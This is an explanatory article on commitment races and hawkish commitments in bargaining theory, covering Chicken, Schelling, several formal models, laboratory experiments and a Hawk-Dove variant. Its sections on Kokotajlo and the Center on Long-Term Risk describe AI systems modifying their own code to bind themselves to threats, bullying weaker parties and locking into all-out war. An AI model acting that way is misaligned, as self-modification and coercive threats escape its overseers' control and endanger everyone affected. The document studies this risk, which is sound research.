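# Commitment races and hawkish commitments when agents do not know their future power

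## What is a commitment race, and what makes a commitment hawkish?

A commitment race is a bargaining situation in which each party gains by binding itself to a demand before it learns what the others have bound themselves to, even though all would do better if all waited. If two parties bind themselves to demands that add up to more than is available, neither can back down, and they end in a breakdown or a fight that both wanted to avoid. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Writers have applied it to wage talks, nuclear deterrence and, more recently, negotiation between artificial agents.

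### Chicken

The simplest model of such a contest is Chicken, which biologists call Hawk-Dove. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or drive straight. A Stanford computer science page gives payoffs from 0 for a crash to 3 for the driver who drives straight while the other swerves. Each cell below lists the first driver's payoff first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives straight |
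| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| First driver drives straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes straight. Going straight is then worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and swerving is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p* = 2 − *p*, so going straight is better when *p* is below one half. The best choice therefore depends on what each driver believes about the other, which the rules of the game do not settle. The game has three equilibria, patterns in which neither driver gains by changing course alone. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver independently goes straight with probability one half, so they crash one time in four and average 1.5 each, less than the 2 each would get if both swerved.

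Suppose one driver tears off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. For the driver who sees this, *p* is 1. That driver can now swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0, so they swerve, and the driver without a wheel gets 3. The driver without a wheel gains only because they destroyed an option and the other driver noticed. If both throw out their wheels at once, neither can swerve and both get 0.

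Throwing out the steering wheel leads to the best outcome for a driver if the other keeps his, and the worst if the other has thrown his out too. The decision whether to commit therefore has the same structure as Chicken, but the drivers make it earlier, when they know less about each other. A New Statesman piece on Chicken as a Cold War metaphor says that the game's logic encouraged behaviour that made the danger worse.

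### Dividing a pie

Chicken gives each player only two moves, but most bargaining is over how much each party gets. Suppose two parties, A and B, can split a pie worth 100 in any way they agree on. If they do not agree, they fight, which destroys 40 and leaves the remaining 60 to the winner. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets, on average, if they reach no agreement. Relative power is how well one party would do compared with the other if they fought, which in this example depends only on A's chance of winning.

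| A's chance of winning | A's disagreement payoff | B's disagreement payoff | Shares for A that both prefer to a fight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3/4 | 45 | 15 | between 45 and 85 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 30 | between 30 and 70 |
| 1/4 | 15 | 45 | between 15 and 55 |

The cost of the fight determines the width of the range of possible bargains, which is 40 in every row, and relative power determines where the range lies. Neither determines which bargain in the range the parties will reach. The economist Schelling started from this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He wrote that "there is no resting place" in the range, because at any point at least one party would have been willing to concede more, and the other party knows it.

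### Binding oneself

Schelling's answer was that the parties settle the matter by tactics, and that one important kind of tactic is to give up freedom of choice voluntarily and irreversibly. His best-known illustration is the sale of a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller won't believe him if he says he will go no higher, because both know he would pay more rather than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away, and the seller must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

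The bet is a commitment, meaning a step that removes or penalises an agent's own later options so that it will act as announced. A commitment is credible if the other party believes that the agent will carry it out. In the example, credibility depends on the size of the penalty. With a forfeit of only $3,000, the buyer would still gain by buying at any price below $17,000, and a seller who worked this out would hold out for nearly that much. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a firm commitment as a penalty so large that the agent prefers in all circumstances to do what it has bound itself to do. He also allows for weaker commitments with smaller penalties.

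It also matters who can undo the commitment. The third party in the house sale collects nothing if the deal goes through at $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Schelling saw this and concluded that such contracts mostly shift the negotiation to someone who the parties hope will be harder to reach or less inclined to concede.

This leads to the point Schelling's essay is remembered for, that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". Before a wage negotiation, union officials stir up their members until the officials could not accept less than $2 even if they wanted to. A government that cannot collect its own taxes may receive aid that a more capable one would not. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff because they cannot open it under threat. In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea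 as a graduate student from reviews of the founding text of game theory, which he had not read. He then saw it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Even the weaker party can gain by committing first. Suppose A has a 3/4 chance of winning a fight over the pie, and B commits first to demanding 50. A would get 50 by agreeing or an expected 45 by fighting, so A agrees. B gets half the pie despite having only a 1/4 chance of winning a war. Relative power limits how much a commitment can extract, but within those limits the advantage goes to whoever commits while the other is still free to respond.

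If A had first bound itself to demand 80, B would have had to choose between getting 20 by accepting and 15 by refusing, and would have accepted. A would have made a hawkish commitment, in which an agent binds itself to demand a large share and to fight, or accept breakdown, if the other party refuses. "Hawkish" has no exact threshold, but Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats helps to locate it. If A announces that it will fight rather than take less than 45, it gives a warning, because it would do so anyway. If A announces that it will fight rather than take less than 80, it makes a threat, because it would actually prefer any share above 45 to a war. Only the threat needs a commitment behind it, since A will not want to carry it out.

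Many commitments are not hawkish, such as a promise to repay a loan. Schelling points out that a company benefits from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to it otherwise. A hawkish commitment can fail even when nobody has made a conflicting commitment. A's demand for 80 works only in the top row of the table. If A's chance of winning is one half, B would get 20 by accepting the demand and an expected 30 by fighting, so B fights.

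### From a tactic to a race

Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Bargaining there ends as soon as somebody makes a firm offer, since the other party can only take it or leave it. He then supposed that the parties bargain by letter, so that an oath binds the writer when the letter is signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may now sign before hearing from the other, and if their demands are incompatible, there is no sale. Schelling noted that this risk of simultaneous commitment gives each party some reason not to commit. He also thought ordinary life was very different, because people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and most of the available methods are ambiguous or uncertain.

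Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considered agents that could easily bind themselves, in particular AI systems that can alter their own code. His argument concerns consequentialists, a term he uses narrowly for agents that choose actions based entirely on expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past malice produced their options.

Such an agent, he argues, is both a bully and a coward. It threatens anyone who might give in and will not retaliate, because it expects to benefit. When it faces a credible threat, it yields if resisting would be worse for it, however unjust the threat. Concern for reputation normally restrains both tendencies: even a consequentialist child will not hand over lunch money if that invites more bullying later. But this restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little. Kokotajlo adds that repeated interaction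 does not guarantee safety, citing the folk theorem, which shows that a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones, can persist as equilibria when the same parties interact repeatedly.

When two agents meet and each is both a bully and a coward, whichever has already committed will find the other compliant, so each wants to commit first. But an agent that waits can learn more and choose a wiser commitment, and Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh these two motives. He claims that the wish to commit first pushes them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger part of a growing sum or passing it on. Each is tempted to end the game early, although both would gain from letting the sum grow.

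An agent commits "first", in this argument, if the other agent learns of its commitment before making its own. In Schelling's postal example, suppose that A signs on Monday and B signs on Tuesday, before A's letter arrives. Although A signed earlier, B did not know this when it signed, so A's letter could not influence B's choice, and the two are as stuck as if they had signed at the same moment. Kokotajlo describes this in terms of each agent's subjective timeline, along which it learns about others and makes choices. A consequentialist submits only to the commitments it has already learned about.

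Knowing less can therefore be an advantage. Schelling observed that a party who cannot receive messages, and is known to be unreachable, may do better because no message from the other party can deter it. An agent in a commitment race likewise has a reason to avoid learning what the others have done and to commit before thinking very hard about them.

### Two ways to end in conflict

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems, neither of them greedy, think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist, and heavily punish, anyone who bullies them. They differ slightly over what counts as bullying. For one, it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead, the best division at which each party gets the same fraction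 of the largest gain it could have made. Many years later the two systems meet, learn about each other, and are locked into all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions coincide when both parties value every unit of a pie equally. Suppose instead that A has no use for more than 60 units of a pie of 100, that B values every unit, and that both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, because that division maximizes the product of their gains. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each the same percentage of the most it could have gained, which was 60 for A and 100 for B. That percentage is 62.5%, so A gets 37.5 and B gets 62.5. If A holds to Nash and B to Kalai-Smorodinsky, A believes it is entitled to 50 and B to 62.5. Their claims add up to 112.5, and each sees the other as the bully. If A held to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, the claims would add up to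 87.5 and they would not fight. The danger arises when each agent has settled on the standard that favours it, as an agent may well do if it fixes its standard early, without consulting anyone.

The second example does not involve fairness. It comes from a research agenda published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can bind its successor to insist on 60% of it. Neither can verify the other's commitment until some time after it is made, so both may lock in 60% before learning of the other's commitment. Their demands then add up to 120% of the resource, and it is too late for either to adjust.

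The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that it would be enough to add an escape clause, such as each AI demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. If one AI will back down on seeing a conflicting commitment, the other has an incentive to make one. An AI that foresees this may prefer to leave the clause out. The same abilities to make and verify commitments would also let an AI commit to cooperating if and only if its counterpart has made the same commitment. The organisation's agenda aims to advance such cooperative uses ahead of the dangerous ones.

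The seriousness of the problem is open to dispute. Kokotajlo labelled his own essay "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that it had stood the test of time. He considers the objection that threats and costly fights are rather rare in human society, and gives three replies. Humans can seldom bind themselves on a whim, whereas software might be able to. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and may care less about reputation. And brutal threats do occur among humans, especially under anarchy. These are reasons to worry about certain kinds of agents, but he does not estimate how common such agents will be. His argument also does not cover agents that refuse on principle to yield to threats, since they are not consequentialists in his sense. Whether more capable agents would refuse in this way is a separate question, and so is the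 position of updateless agents. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior (the probabilities it assigned before learning anything about its own situation), even when later information makes another action look better.

### Does ignorance of one's own future help?

Agents race to commit, and their commitments collide, because they do not know what the other side has committed to. Uncertainty about their own future might have the opposite effect, since an agent that cannot tell how strong it will be, or what it will value, may hesitate to endorse tough demands that it could one day face itself. Whether this removes the incentive to make hawkish commitments depends on who is choosing and what they do not know, so there are three cases to distinguish.

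In the simplest case, one agent decides alone whether to commit, and does not yet know its strength. Suppose A may turn out to have either a 3/4 or a 1/4 chance of winning a fight. If A commits to demanding 80, B gives way if A proves strong but prefers to fight if A proves weak, which leaves A with 15. This gives A a reason to be careful about how much it demands, but not obviously a reason to wait, because B can still commit while A waits.

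The calculation changes if the agents choose one rule for everyone to follow before any of them knows its own strength. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. In deciding whether the rule should permit hawkish commitments, each agent has to consider that it may face such commitments as well as make them, and that fights will break out when two of them conflict. But each agent still knows what it wants, and one that values a very large share much more than a moderate one may decide that permitting hawkish commitments is worth the risk.

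Finally, the agents may have to choose the shared policy without knowing their values either. Each must then consider that it may end up with the aims of whichever party loses. In the fairness example, the two standards differed only because A had no use for more than 60 units. An agent that did not know whether it would have A's wants or B's would have no reason to favour either side. But whether or not they know their values, agents that choose a shared policy face a problem that the lone agent does not, because they will eventually learn who is strong, and something must then hold the strong to the policy.

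## Why do simultaneous commitments end in conflict in bargaining models?

Two parties that each know exactly how strong the other is can still end up in a fight that neither wants. This happens in several economic models, while in others the same parties settle at once. The models differ mainly in what a party knows when it makes its demand and whether it can back down afterwards.

### The Nash demand game

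The mathematician John Nash published the simplest of these models in 1953. Two parties simultaneously demand shares of a fixed amount. If the demands add up to no more than that amount, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose the pie is 100. If B demands 50, A does best by demanding 50, and if B demands 30, A does best by demanding 70. Every pair of demands that adds up to 100 is therefore an equilibrium, and the parties can't work out from the game alone which one to expect. If A expects an even split while B expects to get 70, their demands total 120 and both get nothing. Both demanding the whole pie is also an equilibrium, because a party facing a demand for 100 gets nothing whatever it does.

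The same holds when a breakdown means a fight. In the earlier example, where two equals each expect 30 out of 100 from fighting, any exact division of the 40 in dispute is an equilibrium. The models below are about the amount in dispute, and are easiest to follow if that amount is 100 and a breakdown is worth nothing to either party.

Nash thought that the game pointed to a single answer. As Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) recount in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, he made the size of the pie slightly uncertain, and only one efficient equilibrium survived. They also describe two later changes to the game. When Güth and colleagues let each party wait, they found two equilibria, each giving one party almost everything. When Ellingsen and Miettinen added a chance that a commitment would fail, both parties ended up trying to claim the entire pie. The prediction evidently depends a great deal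 on how commitment works.

### Finding out too late whether one can back down

Vincent Crawford gave the first formal account of conflict through commitment in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, the parties announce their demands before they know how much they would lose by retreating. Each then learns how much it would lose, but not how much the other would, and decides whether to stand firm. If both would lose a lot, neither retreats and they reach an impasse, even though each demand was a reasonable gamble when it was made.

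*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) gives an example of how such costs become known. The activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill when neither could tell which way public opinion would go. Hazare then attracted enormous support, so he would have lost credibility with a great many people if he had backed down. The government had less to lose, and it eventually gave in.

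Dutta also simplified Crawford's model. With probability *q*, a party finds that the penalty for retreating exceeds the value of the whole pie, so it is stuck with its demand. Otherwise it can retreat without penalty. For any *q*, there is an equilibrium in which each party demands 50(1 + *q*), stands firm if it is stuck and gives way if it is not. The parties reach an impasse with probability *q*², the chance that both are stuck.

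If *q* is 0.5, each party demands 75, they fail to agree one time in four, and each gets 37.5 on average. A could guarantee agreement by asking only for the 25 that B's demand leaves over, but 25 is less than 37.5. If *q* is 0.9, each demands 95, they fail to agree 81% of the time, and each gets 9.5 on average. Guaranteeing agreement would then mean asking for only 5, so neither party wants to do it.

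Whether the parties can settle on an even split instead depends on *q*. Suppose that both costs become public after the demands are made, and that B demands 50 while A demands 99. If A is not stuck, it can retreat for free and still take at least 50. If A is stuck and B is not (probability *q*(1 − *q*)), B gives way and A gains 49. If both are stuck (probability *q*²), A loses 50. Demanding 99 therefore raises A's expected payoff whenever *q* is below roughly one half. Dutta proves that no equilibrium is free of conflict in that range, whether the costs become public or stay private. Commitments that usually fail are harder to deter than those that usually hold, because the party attempting one can expect to be able to back down if things go badly.

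This result depends on retreat being either free or prohibitively costly. Dutta also considers costs that can take any value in between, and lets both parties observe them with a slight error. If both face the same cost, conflict disappears, at least when neither party randomises its demand. If their costs are independent, conflict disappears when high costs are likely enough. In this version, demanding more is self-defeating because it makes the opponent more likely to hold firm. If A demands 90, B gets only 10 by giving way, so B holds firm whenever retreat costs more than 10. If A demands 60, B gives way at any cost up to 40.

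### Commitments that may fail

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, derived conflict in a model without private information. The two parties decide simultaneously whether to wait or to try, at a small cost *c*, to commit to a demand. An attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q*, independently of the other party's attempt and of the size of the demand. A party that succeeds can never back down. A party that waited or failed can still accept whatever the other leaves it. If neither is committed, they bargain as usual.

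In the model, suppose that *q* is below 1 and that attempting to commit lowers a party's payoff by a small enough amount. If we then repeatedly discard any choice that does worse than some other choice whatever the opponent does, only one outcome remains. Both parties attempt to commit to the whole pie, and conflict occurs with probability *q*².

A short calculation confirms this. Suppose that two uncommitted parties would split a pie of 100 evenly. Neither has a reason to commit to 50 or less, because a party that waits gets at least as much and saves the cost of trying to commit. Any two commitments above 50 add up to more than 100 and clash, so a party that commits may as well demand the whole pie (or slightly less, to give the other a reason to accept). Each party therefore either waits or tries for the whole pie. The table gives A's average payoff, before the cost of trying.

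| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Both wait | Only A tries | Only B tries | Both try | Chance of conflict if both try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 37.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 95 | 5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the first two rows, A does better by trying to commit, whatever B does. If B waits, trying raises A's payoff from 50 to 75 or 95. If B tries, it raises A's payoff from 25 to 37.5, or from 5 to 9.5. The same is true for B, so both try, and both get less than if they had both waited. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma rather than Chicken, where a driver who knew that the other would not swerve would swerve himself.

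The last row has the structure of Chicken. If B tries and is certain to succeed, A gets nothing whether it tries or not, so it is better off saving the cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three outcomes in this case. In two of them, one party takes everything and the other waits. In the third, each party randomises and conflict is very likely. With a cost of 1, for example, each would try 98% of the time, and they would clash in about 96% of cases. A small chance of failure removes the two peaceful outcomes, because each party then has a reason to try even when its opponent does, since the opponent's attempt might fail while its own succeeds.

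Relative power makes no difference to the chance of conflict here. In the earlier example, with a pie of 100 and 40 in dispute, if *q* is 0.9 and the parties are equally strong, each can expect 33.8, compared with 50 if both had waited. If A has a 3/4 chance of winning a fight, A can expect 48.8 and B 18.8, compared with 65 and 35 if both had waited. In both cases they fight 81% of the time. Knowing precisely how strong they both are doesn't help them, because neither knows whether the other's attempt to commit will succeed.

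The critical assumption is that *q* stays the same whatever a party demands. This suits a commitment device that either works or fails, such as a message that may not arrive. It suits public promises less well, since a leader who promised voters the impossible can probably retreat more easily than one who promised something reasonable. It also matters that neither party can see whether the other's attempt succeeded before making its own.

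### When a party can retreat at a known price

Conflict disappears in some models where both parties know in advance the penalty for backing down. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo 1996), each party claims a share of the pie and can later give up part of the claim at a penalty. The parties reach agreement in the model's only equilibrium. Their commitments affect only how they divide the pie, and a party gets more if its penalty for each further concession is higher.

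In the simplest case, A and B lose fixed amounts *a* and *b* respectively for each unit they retreat, and A's share is (1 + *a*)/(2 + *a* + *b*). If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, A gets two thirds of the pie. This is Schelling's point that weakness can be strength, but there is no danger of a clash here, because both parties can work out who would have to give way and so choose compatible demands from the start.

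The penalty for retreating also limits how much a party can safely demand. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and B has claimed 50 and loses 2 for every unit it gives up. If A demands 60, B can give way and get 40 minus a penalty of 20, which is better than the zero it would get from a breakdown. If A demands 80, B would get 20 but lose 60, so it stands firm. The most A can demand without causing a breakdown is about 66.

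*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) uses costs of this kind in a model where the parties can try again after a failed round, so a clash delays agreement but does not permanently destroy the pie. If the parties would never stick to a plan that both wanted to abandon, they agree immediately. Without that condition, the model also has equilibria in which they open with extreme demands, refuse to concede, and agree only after several rounds of softer demands. This delay is wasteful but has an upper limit.

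Commitments may also wear off by themselves. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, each party can bind itself to an offer with a commitment that lapses at a random time. The parties start with incompatible offers and wait until one of the commitments lapses. They always agree eventually, and the faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. So incompatible commitments need not lead to permanent conflict, although the parties can also lose a lot by waiting.

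### Pretending to be stubborn

A party that cannot bind itself may still gain from the possibility that it is the kind of party that never gives in. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, suppose that each bargainer has a small chance of being irrational, meaning that it will hold out for a fixed share forever. A rational bargainer can then imitate an irrational one and hope that the other gives way. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the model to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to quit.

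Suppose two parties are dividing 100, each holds out for 60, and a year's delay reduces the value of any deal by 10% for each. B can get 40 now by giving way, or 60 if it holds out and A gives way first, a gain of 20. B loses 4 a year by waiting, so it is indifferent between waiting and giving way if A gives way at a rate of 20% a year. The same holds for A. The longer neither concedes, the more convinced each becomes that the other is stubborn. If each began with a 1% chance of being stubborn, a rational party would take about 23 years to give up all hope. Because each is indifferent throughout between waiting and taking 40 at once, a rational party's expected payoff is only 40. An even split would give it 50, and the difference is lost to delay.

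The outcome improves when the parties can choose which stubborn demand to imitate. Suppose that A holds out for 55 and B for 60. A's demand leaves B more than B's leaves A, so B loses more by waiting, and A must give way faster to keep B indifferent between waiting and giving way. If A still holds out, B becomes convinced that A is stubborn sooner than A becomes convinced that B is. If the initial chance of stubbornness is one in a hundred, B has to make up for this by giving way at the very start with a probability of about 40%. If the chance is one in a million, that probability rises to about 78%. Because a slightly more modest demand gives a party such a large advantage, competition brings the demands closer together.

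Abreu and Gul show that delay and waste disappear as the chance of irrationality goes to zero. In that limit, if the parties can imitate a wide enough range of demands, their shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates, so a party that discounts the future at 5% a year gets twice as much as one that discounts it at 10%.

Reputation thus replaces the sudden clash with a slow contest in which the parties watch each other. It would be risky to infer from this that commitment races are much safer, because a party that has actually bound itself, unlike one that imitates stubbornness, cannot change its mind after seeing what the other does.

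### The race to be first

Now suppose that A and B make their attempts one after the other, and that B sees whether A has succeeded. B gives way if A has succeeded and makes its own attempt if A has failed. With *q* at 0.9, A now averages 90.5 and B 9.5. B gets what it would have got if they had moved together, while A gets that plus the 81 that would have been lost to conflict. Letting B see the result of A's attempt removes the conflict, but it also makes going first much more valuable than going second.

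Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied first-mover advantage in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In their model, two firms decide when to adopt a technology whose price falls over time. The first to adopt gains at the other's expense, but a firm that adopts early pays more.

In a bargaining version, the party that commits first might get 70 and the other 30. Preparing a commitment costs 60 today, and the cost falls by 10 each year until it reaches zero in year six. If A were sure of going first, it would wait until year six and keep all 70. But B would rather commit slightly sooner and keep nearly 70 than settle for 30, and A would rather commit sooner still. The planned date keeps moving earlier until it reaches year two, when a commitment costs 40. The first party then keeps 30 after its costs, the same as the other party gets, so going first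 no longer has any advantage and neither has a reason to move earlier.

In this example, the two parties lose 40 by committing too early. They do not commit to conflicting demands, because each sees at once when the other has committed. In Kokotajlo's commitment races, agents could lose both by committing too early and by committing to conflicting demands.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that a first-mover advantage need not start a race. If the gain from preempting the other firm is small enough compared with the gain from waiting, there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late. They also showed that the payoffs of leaders and followers need not become equal when more than two firms compete.

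### What people do in the laboratory

Experimental results are more hopeful than the predictions of most of these models, though the experiments test only part of the theory. Chlaß and Miettinen recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, to bargain in pairs over 12 euros. In each pair, a proposer suggested a division and a responder could accept or refuse it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each participant played 16 rounds, with a new partner every time.

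The experiment used three versions of the game, with 96 participants in each. In the ordinary version, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In the second, the responder could commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both parties committed at the same time, then learned each other's commitments. All commitments were irrevocable and certain to hold.

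If people cared only about money and played perfectly, a responder who could commit would demand 10 euros and get it. No responder demanded that much, and their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, a little over half. Responders still gained from being able to commit, earning over 2 euros more by the last round than in the ordinary game.

In the third version, which is the most relevant here, a proposer gains nothing by committing, since they can wait for the responder's commitment and then claim whatever is left. Proposers committed anyway, so the two sides' commitments could easily have clashed, and they did clash more often in the early rounds. But responders made fewer ambitious commitments than when only they could commit, and by the end almost everyone in both roles demanded 5 or 6 euros. Agreement was then about 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game, where proposers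 kept making low offers that responders refused. Chlaß and Miettinen think that people were responding to restraint with kindness, or that they cared about both sides having equal opportunities.

This is good evidence that people can avoid a clash when there is an obvious fair division and they have time to learn that others will choose it. It is weaker evidence against Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction, because every commitment was certain to succeed, and the prisoner's dilemma in their model appears only when an attempt can fail. The participants also met 16 partners from the same group, while two parties in a commitment race may meet only once.

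Other experiments found less restraint. Chlaß and Miettinen describe work by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Responders who knew of the proposer's commitment before choosing committed no differently from those who did not. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model by introducing stubborn players into the laboratory. Participants imitated the stubborn players, much as the theory predicts, but some did the reverse and opened with demands that gave the stubborn players what they wanted.

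### Which assumptions bring about the conflict

Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* sets out the conditions under which conflict occurs with probability *q*². The parties must commit before negotiating, and their commitments must be irreversible, cheap and not certain to succeed. One should add that neither party sees the other's commitment in time. Miettinen's later survey, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), concludes that costly commitments with uncertain success may make inefficiency unavoidable.

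How much payoff a party will give up to attempt a commitment depends on how reliable commitments are. In the example with a pie of 100, trying to commit to the whole pie is better than waiting, even against an opponent who is also trying, as long as the attempt reduces the party's payoff by less than 50*q*(1 − *q*). The limit is 12.5 when *q* is 0.5, 4.5 when *q* is 0.9, and about 0.5 when *q* is 0.99. Almost perfect commitments cause the most frequent conflict, but even a small loss from attempting one would therefore mean that the parties are no longer both driven to try. One of them might still try while the other waits, which avoids a war but leaves the party that waited with almost nothing.

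Being able to back down from a commitment helps bargainers avoid conflict only if they can predict how this will work. In Muthoo's model, they know how much each would lose by backing down, and they avoid conflict entirely. In Crawford's model, they learn this only after making their demands, so they may find that both would lose too much by backing down.

The number of parties and the voting rule also matter. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, each member of a group can declare that it will reject any proposal giving it less than some minimum, and the declaration binds with a fixed probability. If the group needs unanimous consent, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful conflict, and peaceful equilibria exist only when the group is small and declarations are likely to bind. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can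 leave a greedy member out of the deal, so it may gain nothing from a tough commitment. When there are only two parties, neither can be left out because any agreement needs both.

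## Does an agent that does not know its own strength gain by committing first?

Bargainers who know both sides' strength can avoid demands that the other would rather fight than accept. An agent that binds itself before it knows its own strength risks making such a demand, because the other party may turn out to be stronger and refuse. Whether this risk justifies waiting depends mostly on how well a strong party would do in a fight.

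### Committing before the strengths are known

In this invented example, A and B have a pie of 100 to divide, and each is equally likely to prove the stronger. Before either knows who is stronger, each can lock in a demand for 70 or wait. Later, they both learn who is stronger, and then they bargain. If both waited, the stronger gets 60 and the weaker gets 40. If they fight, the stronger gets 45, the weaker gets 10, and the rest is lost.

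Suppose only A locks in its demand, which leaves 30 for B. If B is weak, it accepts, because it would get only 10 from a fight. If B is strong, it fights and gets 45. A therefore gets 70 when B is weak and 10 when B is strong, an average of 40, while B averages 37.5. If both lock in 70, they always fight and average 27.5 each. A does better by waiting, whatever B does (first row of the table).

| What a fight leaves the stronger party | Both wait | Only A locks in | Only B locks in | Both lock in |
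| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 50 | 40 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 17.5 |

*A's average payoff. A fight leaves the weaker party with 10 in both rows.*

In the second row, fighting is more destructive, and the stronger party gets only 25 from it. Even a strong B now prefers to accept 30, so A gets 70 whether it turns out to be strong or weak. The game has become Chicken. Not knowing its own strength gives A a reason to hold back only if a strong B would resist.

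If a strong opponent would resist, no other demand does better than waiting either, at least in this simple setting. Let *d* be the demand and *w* be what the weaker party gets from a fight. A weak opponent accepts only if 100 − *d* is at least *w*, so *d* + *w* cannot be more than 100. A lone committer gets *d* half the time and *w* the other half, which averages at most 50. But the difference can be very small. With *w* at 10, demanding 89 yields an average of 49.5, so an agent that valued a very large share more than proportionally could easily prefer the gamble.

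The result also depends on the odds being even. If A thinks it has a probability *p* of being the stronger, waiting is worth 40 + 20*p* as long as B waits too, and locking in 70 is worth 10 + 60*p*. Committing is therefore better for A only if it is more than 75% sure that it is the stronger.

A can also choose a demand that even a strong opponent would accept. In the first row, if A locks in 54, a strong B gets 46 by accepting and 45 by fighting, so it accepts. A then gets 54 for certain, which is better than the 50 it could expect by waiting. If both parties do this, their demands add up to 108 and they fight, so the game is again Chicken, though with much less to gain. An agent that knew it was the stronger could have demanded just under 90. An agent that doesn't know its strength therefore does best with a far less hawkish commitment, but it still has a reason to commit. It loses that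 reason only if a strong party would get at least half of the original pie from a fight, which requires a fight that destroys little or is very one-sided.

A's incentive to commit also depends on whether B learns its strength before it answers. Suppose B must accept or refuse A's demand for 70 without knowing its strength. In the first row, B can expect 27.5 from a fight, so it accepts the remaining 30 and A gets 70. B's knowledge is what deters A, and if neither party knows its strength when B answers, A has as much reason to commit as in the second row.

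### How ignorance can increase fighting

Biologists have studied what happens when neither side can wait to find out more. In their version of Hawk-Dove, two animals compete for a prize, and each acts as a Hawk, which is ready to fight, or a Dove, which retreats from a Hawk. Two Doves share the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 4.

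If the animals know nothing about their own strength, each Hawk has an even chance of winning a fight, so a fight is worth (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. Every payoff is then 1 less than in the earlier Chicken table, so Hawk and Dove still do equally well when half of all opponents play Hawk. At any other proportion, the less common strategy does better and spreads, so evolution brings the population back to half Hawks. Two Hawks then fight in 25% of encounters.

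Now suppose that each animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's. Strength is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the stronger animal always wins. Animals above some threshold *x* play Hawk and the rest play Dove. An animal exactly at the threshold is weaker than every Hawk it meets. If it plays Hawk, it gets 2 against a Dove, with probability *x*, and loses 4 against a Hawk, with probability 1 − *x*, so its expected payoff is 6*x* − 4. If it plays Dove, it gets 1 against another Dove and nothing against a Hawk, so its expected payoff is *x*. The two payoffs are equal when *x* is 0.8. Only the strongest fifth of animals therefore play Hawk, and two Hawks meet in 4% of encounters.

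These numbers illustrate a result from *If animals know their own fighting ability* (McNamara and Houston, 2005). Fights are less common when animals know their own ability than in the standard game, where abilities are unknown or do not differ. This holds even when animals know nothing about their opponents.

An animal that does not know its own strength gives itself even odds in every fight, so the weak fight as often as the strong. An informed animal of middling strength knows that its opponents in a fight would be the strongest animals. In the example, knowing their own strength raises the animals' average payoff from 0.5 to 0.92. Even the weakest gain, because they get 0.8 by staying out of fights and meeting few Hawks.

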